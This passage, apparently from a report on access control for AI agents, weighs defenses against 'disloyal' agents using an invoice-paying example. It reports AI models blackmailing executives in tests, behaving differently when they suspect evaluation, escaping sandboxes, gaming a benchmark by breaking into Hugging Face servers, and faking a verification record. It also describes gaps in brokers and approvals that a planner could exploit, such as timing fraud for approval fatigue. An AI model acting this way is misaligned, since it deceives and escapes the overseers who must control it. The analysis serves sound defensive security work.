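An agent can be disloyal in this sense without malice. Suppose training rewarded the model for clearing invoices quickly. The agent might record a telephone check that nobody made so that a payment could go through. No outsider misled it, and the false entry wasn't an accident, since the agent would make it again whenever a check held up an invoice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares the agent to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the employer's goals.

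The difference matters because faults are roughly random, while a disloyal component chooses its actions to get a particular result. The accounts payable role allows 2,000 actions, of which 400 change a supplier's bank details. If a fault picked two actions at random, the chance of changing a supplier's details and then paying that supplier would be 400/2,000 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. A component that wanted that result would take those two steps. A forger who wanted it would have to trick the agent into taking them, and usually can't see what the agent is able to do.

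| Mechanism | Faulty program | Deceived deputy | Disloyal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, but the agent can search the whole role |
| Separation of duties | Works if the checkers err on different cases | Works if the checkers read different evidence | Fails if both checkers share the aim |
| Capabilities | Strong if each token is narrow | Strong if each token is narrow | Limit reach, but not the choice among tokens |
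| Data labels | Catch misdirected data, but not a misread amount | Strong | Protect secrets better than payments |
| Delegation tokens | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, but the forger is outside the chain | Limit the damage, but the agent is a valid link in the chain |
| Logs | Lead to a repair | Lead to the email, if the log includes inputs | Show the act, but perhaps no cause |

A role blocks the same actions whatever the reason for attempting them, so the first row is nearly uniform. But a disloyal component can use more of its surplus authority than a faulty one, because it can look for the worst permitted action, which a fault would rarely trigger.

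Separation of duties depends on how the second checker differs from the first. A checker that makes different mistakes can help catch faults, and one that uses different evidence can help catch forgeries. Catching disloyalty requires a checker with different aims, and two copies of one model may have the same aims.

A token limited to one invoice leaves little to misuse in any of the three cases. With a broader token, such as one that allows refunds to any account, a faulty agent will occasionally make a bad refund, a forger can try to trigger one, and a disloyal agent can make one whenever that serves its aim.

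Data labels work best against forgers because they record which text came from outside. They can also stop a faulty agent from sending confidential prices to the wrong supplier, though they won't show that it misread $480 as $4,800 on a trusted purchase order. A malicious planner still can't leak labelled secrets, but it can bypass the labels on payments by writing an account number into the plan.

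A delegation token limits the loss from any cause and shows the company whose access to cut off. The company can't use it to distinguish a disloyal payment from a proper one, because both carry the same valid delegation chain.

Logs record an action but don't prevent it. After a fault or a deception, an investigator can look for the misread digit or the forged email. If the agent was disloyal, there may be nothing like that to find, and the agent's own explanation is poor evidence. The investigator would have to compare many payments to notice, for example, that the telephone checks always took zero seconds.

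### What simulated companies showed

The best-known test evidence of disloyalty is now mostly out of date. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. Each agent had a harmless business goal and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the agent learned from the mailbox that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

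The researchers acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. It left the agent few other ways to protect its goal and placed the compromising fact right beside the threat. Some models' output also described the scenario as a possible test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which its output stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that this was an evaluation. The overall rates may therefore be too high to predict behaviour in ordinary offices, and too low for an agent that treats the situation as real. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

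Gomez repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Without any countermeasure, the average blackmail rate was 38.73%. When the agent could refer the matter to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.21%. Anthropic later reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards never blackmailed anyone in its version of the test. This is progress, but a developer can train against a test it knows about, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations that no test covers.

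More recent tests examine whether an agent stays inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to leave one. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Help Net Security, November 2026). A company could therefore change the rate of this behaviour more than twelvefold by switching the model behind an account, without changing the account itself.

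Neither figure measures hostility. A clerk who borrows a colleague's password to finish the day's work also exceeds their authority, usually without meaning the employer harm. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were supposed to have network access only to install software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's technical report adds that many of them shared one set of credentials, which OpenAI had issued so they could fetch packages from that service.

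The agents obtained far more authority than that. Between 10 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI, reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

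The agents were outside attackers to Hugging Face but insiders to OpenAI, which had given them their accounts and their task.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to attempts to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most agents already had the correct answer. They kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

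This fits the definition of a disloyal component. For days, the agents pursued an aim that no outsider had given them and that OpenAI would have rejected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the episode primarily as a security issue and later as models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that playing the episode down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point.

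There is still good reason not to assume the same of the invoice agent. An internal research model did most of the damage, and it ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during this test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that disloyalty depends on the whole agent and its task as well as on the model's weights.

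Anthropic's cases from the same period are harder to classify. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet. To the extent that Claude believed what it was told, it was a deceived deputy that its own operator had accidentally misled. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity to enter anyone's systems.

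### Controls for human insiders

Employers use vetting, deterrence, two-person rules, compulsory leave and dismissal against human insiders. Each control works differently when the insider is software.

*Vetting* relies on a person's past. Theis lists significant debt, bankruptcy and living beyond one's means as warning signs of fraud, and reports that in CERT's collection of cases such behaviour was visible before any technical sign. The invoice agent has no debts or life outside the computer that colleagues could observe. The nearest substitute may be its written reasoning. OpenAI had not applied its automated monitoring of reasoning to these tests, but found that it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

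On the other hand, the company can run 3,000 copies of the agent and watch each one handle a tempting invoice, which no employer can do with a job applicant. If none of them steals, a standard statistical rule lets the company be 95% confident that the true theft rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 200 invoices a day, that still allows one theft every five days, and the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the test as at work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but this is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that passes such tests. Testing can still catch agents that misbehave openly, as 39% of the Mythos 5 scenarios showed.

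*Deterrence* loses most of its effect on an agent, for the same reasons that legal sanctions do. Theis also recommends positive incentives, such as fair treatment, recognition and support from supervisors, because threats alone can make an employee more resentful. Fairness and recognition have no obvious use with an agent, but relieving pressure may help. CERT's account of how people become insiders includes stressors, and in both the blackmail scenario and the Hugging Face incident the agent had a goal it could not reach by permitted means. Gomez's escalation channel gave the agent a permitted alternative. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. The invoice company could similarly let its agent mark a bill "unresolved" without counting that as a failure.

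Two-person rules assume that a dishonest clerk takes a risk by approaching a colleague. The Hugging Face incident offers mixed evidence on whether this holds for agents. Many joined in, although they were supposed to be working separately. Others declined on ethical grounds, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data, so agents in the same test did not all pursue the same aim. But OpenAI's account mentions no agent that reported the others to a person, and being reported is what a dishonest clerk fears most. A company would do better to pair its agent with a clerk or ordinary code than with another agent.

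*Compulsory leave* exposes frauds that need daily upkeep. Many banks require staff in sensitive posts to take two weeks off in a row, during which a colleague does their work and may find the false entries. This control is much stronger with software, because the company can pause the agent without notice, give the same invoices to a different model, and compare the results. It could repeat this every week on a random sample of invoices. A second copy of the same model would be a poor substitute because it might make the same false entries.

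*Dismissal* also works better on software in one respect. Theis lists summary dismissal among the responses that can raise the risk from a human insider, who leaves with a grievance and a memory of how things work. A deleted session takes neither with it. But dismissing software requires finding every copy and everything it left behind. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July the company had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version. It could also lock away the weights. The invoice company can't do that with a model it rents. It can only cancel the agent's credentials and stop sending it work.

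### Assuming the worst of every output

The *untrusted-model assumption* is the design rule that security must hold even if an adversary chooses every output of the model. Under this rule, designers don't have to tell loyal agents from disloyal ones. Dantuluri and Sundi write, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." They have an outside attacker in mind, but the rule also covers a disloyal component.

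Critics can object to these defenses because no one has proved that a deployed model has hostile aims of its own. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took unsafe actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Its monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. The defenses can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. With its checks on, FIDES completed little more than half as many banking tasks as an ordinary agent.

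The usual reply is that the assumption isn't a claim about motive. A $5,000 limit on a clerk's payments isn't an accusation of theft, and it also catches typing errors. This reply is right but incomplete. Forgers exist whether or not disloyal models do, and a limit that holds for every possible output protects against mistakes, forgeries and hidden aims. The company can conclude that its own agent should have no route to other people's servers without settling what the Hugging Face agents "wanted".

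However, the reply depends on what the agent is able to do. Dantuluri and Sundi assume that the software enforcing the limits is correct and that the adversary does not compromise it. The Hugging Face agents compromised the systems meant to contain them. The guarantee does not cover an agent that can find unknown flaws in the software enforcing its limits, whatever its motives.

Even a perfect gate leaves the harm that an agent can do with the authority it properly holds. Let P be the set of action sequences that the controls permit, and L(a) the loss from sequence a. If an adversary may choose every output, the company knows only that

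loss ≤ max { L(a) : a ∈ P }.

For the original invoice agent, the worst single round of payments would cost $2 million. If the agent saved $50,000 a year and the only possible loss were the full $2 million, using it would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that loss were below 2.5%. The company can't get this probability from the assumption. It has to estimate it from the model's past behaviour and test results, so it must again ask what the agent is inclined to do.

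The company can instead shrink P, for example with one-invoice tokens, until the worst case is tolerable. For some jobs that isn't possible. The agents in Anthropic's fictional companies needed only their ordinary permission to send email to blackmail someone, and Proposition 1 shows why a monitor that ignores content can't prevent that kind of misuse. Judgement is even harder to protect. If an adversary may have chosen every output, the company can't rely on the agent's answer to "Is this bill genuine?", and if it acts on the answer, it is no longer assuming the worst case.

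Dantuluri and Sundi promise only that a hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority "explicitly delegated to it". CISA's definition of insider threat begins with authorised access, so an agent that harms the company while staying within its authority can fit that definition without breaking the promise.

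## What can take the place of the single principal

Keeping an agent within its delegated authority covers only part of what access control used to get from a principal. A clerk who pays a supplier does four jobs at once:

- *Holding authority:* the payment service accepts the clerk's credentials.
- *Answering for the act:* the clerk can explain the payment and may lose their job over it.
- *Supplying the intention:* the clerk decided to pay this bill.
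- *Being the unit of containment:* if the company suspends the clerk, the payments stop.

The employer may have to cover the loss, but an investigator can still use the clerk's name in the log to trace each job to the right person.

With the invoice agent, the single principal's jobs are split among different parties. The agent's account holds the authority. A person or a company has to answer for the payment, because the agent has nothing to lose. The intention starts with the manager who said "pay today's bills", but the model fills in the details, some of which may come from a forger. To stop the payments, the company may have to revoke a session, an account or a model version, depending on where the fault is.

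Splitting the jobs isn't a defect in itself. When an assistant books flights on a director's card, the director holds the authority and the assistant chooses the flights. This works because both know who does what.

Three proposals are meant to make the split equally clear for agents. The first is to apply existing security tools properly. The second is to register each agent as a principal with a named human *sponsor* who is accountable for it. The third is to leave the credentials with a *credential broker*, an outside service that carries out approved operations for the agent.

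| Job | Existing tools | Registration with a sponsor | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding authority | The agent's workload, for a short time | The agent's own account | The broker, within limits the user approves |
| Answering for the act | The software's owner, if anyone has recorded one | The sponsor | The user who gave the approval |
| Supplying the intention | Whoever instructed the agent | Whoever instructed the agent, who may not be the sponsor | The user, if they read what they approve |
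| Being the unit of containment | The workload's credentials | The account | The session or the approval |

Three attacks on the invoice company help compare the alternatives to a single principal. In the first, a forger emails a $4,800 bill in the name of supplier 212, with a note giving 7719 as the supplier's new account number. In the second, a thief copies whatever token the agent holds. In the third, a disloyal planner tries to send money to account 7719 without outside prompting.

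### The case that nothing new is needed

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. In their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies similarly regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to secure agents within existing frameworks, not as a separate discipline.

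Recent incidents give this view some support. Engineers could have prevented both the Kiro outage and the Instagram takeovers with methods they already had.

Suppose the invoice company follows this advice. The agent gets a workload identity with a certificate that lasts an hour. Its role has three permissions: fetch messages, look up suppliers, and pay up to $5,000 to the account on file. Only a clerk can change bank details. The forged invoice then plays out as follows:

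1. The agent reads the note and tries to change supplier 212's bank details. The database refuses.
2. The agent may still pay the bill to the account on file. The $4,800 then goes to the real supplier, who wasn't owed it, and the company can ask for it back.
3. The forger gets nothing unless the clerk who handles bank changes also believes the note.

The agencies warn that tokens are easiest to steal when organisations keep them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The thief does no better with this token, because it expires within an hour and can be used only to pay real suppliers. If the company also ties it to a private key, a copy of the token is useless without that key.

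The disloyal planner can't pay account 7719 either. It can still overpay real suppliers by up to $5,000 at a time, and the log will record those payments but not stop them. Careful least privilege still prevents the direct theft in all three cases, which is a strong argument for starting with it.

It is hard to get organisations to limit an agent to the permissions it needs and check each call. Parkinson and colleagues write that organisations rarely achieve least privilege in practice, and the frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic examined do not check each call by default. Defenders of role-based security can blame bad practice rather than bad theory, but their proposal is weak if they don't explain why companies that have neglected these tools will start using them. The approach also works unusually well in the invoice example because paying invoices is a narrow job that needs only three permissions.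 An agent that might do anything for its user can't be limited to such a small role.

Existing tools also don't make anyone responsible for an agent's actions, since a certificate identifies a workload but not a person. The agencies concede that governance mechanisms built for people "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents". *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* (Hale, 2026) also favours reframing familiar security, but adds that agents need their own identities, controls and accountability, requirements that already come close to registration.

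### A named person for every agent

The case for registering agents starts with South's observation that an agent can switch between working on its own and working on someone's behalf. South concludes that it needs its own credentials, permissions and audit trail. A sponsor then provides the accountability that the 1975 definition of a principal assumed. Microsoft's directory can already record an agent's sponsor.

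Suppose the company registers the invoice agent, names the head of accounts as its sponsor and keeps the narrow role. Registration adds no check on the forged bill, so the agent still pays it. Afterwards, the log shows which agent paid and the registry shows who sponsors it, so the head of accounts has to explain why the agent could pay a bill without matching it to an order. A sponsor who expects to have to explain this has a reason to add the check in advance.

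The stolen token lets the thief send requests under a trusted name. The agencies warn that this impersonation can go unnoticed, because detection tools flag departures from an agent's normal behaviour. Once somebody notices, the sponsor can disable this one account without stopping the company's other software.

The disloyal planner's payments also appear in the log under the right name, and the sponsor has to answer for something that no person intended. At 200 invoices a day, the head of accounts can't have looked at each payment. Blaming them for an individual payment makes little sense, but it is reasonable to hold them responsible for the agent's limits and checks, much as a supervisor answers for how a department works. For this to be fair, the sponsor needs the power to narrow the agent's role, pause the agent, or refuse to sponsor it.

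The registry must also be updated when staff change. When the head of accounts leaves, somebody must take over the agent or shut it down. If a junior clerk gives the agent its instructions, the log must record the clerk's name as well as the sponsor's, because the intention came from the clerk.

South also warns that vendors could each build their own identity system for agents. Developers would then have to integrate them one by one, and a company could end up with several security models with different risks.

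### Credentials the agent never holds

In *SUDP*, Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) call the usual way of letting an agent act "authorization by exposure", because it puts a reusable secret where the agent can reach it. They cite an audit of 17,022 published agent skills (packages of instructions and code) that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520, about 3%. A credential broker keeps the secret out of the agent's reach.

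Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a broker that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail. It uses the OAuth scopes that each service already publishes:

1. The agent starts with no permissions except those the user has made permanent.
2. It submits a plan that lists the tool calls it wants to make.
3. MiniScope finds the least costly set of scopes that covers the plan.
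4. If the agent lacks any of those scopes, MiniScope asks the user to allow them always, for this session, once, or not at all.
5. The agent makes its calls with a session token. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes, then adds the user's real credentials and forwards it.

For step 3, let x_v be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimises

Σ cost(v) · x_v,

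subject to the condition that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Suppose the invoice agent plans to look up a supplier and make a payment. A lookup scope permits 4 operations, a payment scope permits 3, and a scope for the whole accounts system permits 20. The lookup and payment scopes cost 7 together, so MiniScope requests those two and not the broad one.

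The choice is often less obvious because several scopes can permit the same operation, as is true of 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues use the cost model to settle such cases and don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting operations also gives a harmless lookup the same weight as a change of bank details, though a company could assign its own weights.

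Zhu and colleagues also used their method to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it modify and delete emails, although its interface advertised only reading them.

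Suppose the manager has approved scopes for reading mail, looking up suppliers and making payments. If the forged note leads the agent to add a step that changes supplier 212's bank details, that step needs a new scope, so MiniScope prompts the manager, who can refuse. But the forger may not need that step. If the note instead leads the agent to put account 7719 into an ordinary payment call, MiniScope forwards the call because the payment scope covers every payee. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that repeat a permitted call with different arguments. A disloyal planner could exploit the same gap.

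A thief who copies the session token doesn't get the payment credential, but could presumably still make payments through MiniScope until the session ended, since MiniScope accepts any call with a valid token and an approved scope.

### Approving one operation at a time

SUDP, short for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, closes the gap over payees by tying each approval to an exact operation. Yu and colleagues call their broker the custodian. A payment takes five steps:

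1. The agent proposes an operation o, such as "pay $800 to account 4410 for invoice 7731, once, within five minutes". It refers to the payment credential by a label and never sees the credential itself.
2. The custodian adds a random number r, which works only once, and sends both to the manager's phone.
3. The phone displays the operation. If the manager approves it with a passkey (a key that stays on the device and that a fingerprint or PIN unlocks), the phone signs the value β = H(label, r, H(o)), where H computes a digest and the label marks what the signature is for.
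4. The same approval releases a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the stored credential.
5. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it received, checks the signature, makes the payment, and returns only the result to the agent.

If anyone changes one digit of the account number after the manager approves, β changes and the signature no longer matches. Yu and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who controls the agent and the network can neither obtain the credential nor run an operation that the user didn't authorise. The proof also assumes that o includes every detail that matters and that the phone displays it accurately. If o left out the account number, an attacker could change that number without invalidating the signature.

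With the forged invoice, the manager's phone shows a payment of $4,800 to account 7719. A manager who compares the account number with the supplier's confirmed details will refuse. If the manager approves, the custodian sends the money to the forger. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the protocol enforces whatever the user signs.

SUDP works best against theft, because the agent's machine holds nothing a thief could reuse. The custodian becomes the more attractive target, because it holds decrypted credentials in memory while it carries out an operation. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian on hardware that protects that memory.

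The disloyal planner can't make a payment by itself. It also can't misdescribe one, because the phone builds its display from the operation, not from the agent's explanation. But it can choose which payments to propose and when.

These results hold only if the manager approves each payment individually. SUDP also lets users approve unlimited repetitions until an expiry time, which Yu and colleagues intend for low-risk actions such as reading an inbox. MiniScope's "always allow" lasts until someone withdraws it. A manager who gives either kind of approval for payments restores standing authority. The credential stays safe with the broker, but a forger may still be able to use it through the agent.

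### When approval becomes a habit

South predicted that people would face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most of the requests were probably safe.

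In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt partway through each tester's coding session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a manager might take more care with the company's money. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to emphasise the failings of manual review. Still, the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout.

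If the invoice agent handles 200 bills a day and the manager must approve each payment, three-quarters of the prompts come after the first 50. At the testers' rates, 19 out of 20 forgeries in that part of the day would get through, so a planner with its own aims would do best to wait until then.

MiniScope prompts users less often because one approval can cover many calls. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests, and 18% to 60% of them needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. For someone making 200 requests a day, that would be 36 to 120 prompts a day. The simulation couldn't show whether real people would read them. Yu and colleagues haven't measured the burden of approval and list it as an open problem.

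Claude Code's users were much more critical when the agent presented whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. People reject plans for many reasons, such as disliking the approach, so this doesn't mean they would catch 39% of dangerous ones. But it suggests that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. SUDP can take one signature for a list of operations, although a list of 200 payments could easily go unread too.

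The invoice company would do better to send the manager only the exceptions. Ordinary code could release payments that match an open order and a confirmed account, and SUDP could handle the rest. If four bills a day fail to match, the manager gets four prompts, each with a reason to look closely. The head of accounts, as sponsor, would be responsible for the matching rule. A bill that matches a fraudulent order would still get through.

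### Who writes the rules and what they cost

The proposals differ on who must write that matching rule. With existing tools, an administrator defines the role before the agent starts work. A sponsor may take over that responsibility but still needs someone with the technical skill to define the role. MiniScope avoids most of this work by reusing the scopes that services publish, but it inherits their coarseness. SUDP leaves the approval policy to the company.

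A language model could write the policy, but its mistakes would be easy to miss. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading commercial models of 2025 to choose the scopes for a plan, the models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, though current models would probably do better. Most of the errors granted too much access, which doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so nobody has a reason to complain.

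*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* proposes judging least privilege by its false denials, delay and burden on users as well as by the attacks it prevents. Both brokers add negligible computing delay. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to an agent's running time, and SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call, not counting the time a person takes to respond.

Human approval takes far longer. If the manager spends 10 seconds on each of 200 payments, approval takes about 33 minutes a day and may catch very little. Spending a minute to check each payment properly takes three hours and 20 minutes. An agent that works overnight also has to wait until morning for its approvals. Narrow roles cause similar delays, since an honest supplier who changes banks has to wait for a clerk.

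### What governments advise

The joint guidance of May 2026 draws on all three proposals but is more cautious than any of them. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives, including eliminating a low-value process instead of automating it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Centre's parent agency, summarises the advice as incremental deployment with strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. TinyFish, an AI company, highlights a passage in which the agencies ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

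The agencies' example of excessive privilege closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to approve payments. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

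A company that followed this guidance strictly would probably not let the invoice agent send payments. The agent could read the bills and prepare the payments, and a clerk would release them. This greatly limits what a forger can do through the agent alone, but it brings back the problem of a person approving 200 items a day.

In July, a later notice from the Australian Signals Directorate recommended live monitoring, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* also lists requiring human approval for high-impact actions and giving an agent more autonomy only as confidence in it grows.

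An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate describes an AI assistant booking gym classes. According to the ABC News report it cites, the assistant reserved classes beyond the period the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. Limiting agents to tasks that seem low-risk, such as booking a gym class, therefore offers little protection unless someone also checks what their access lets them do to other people.
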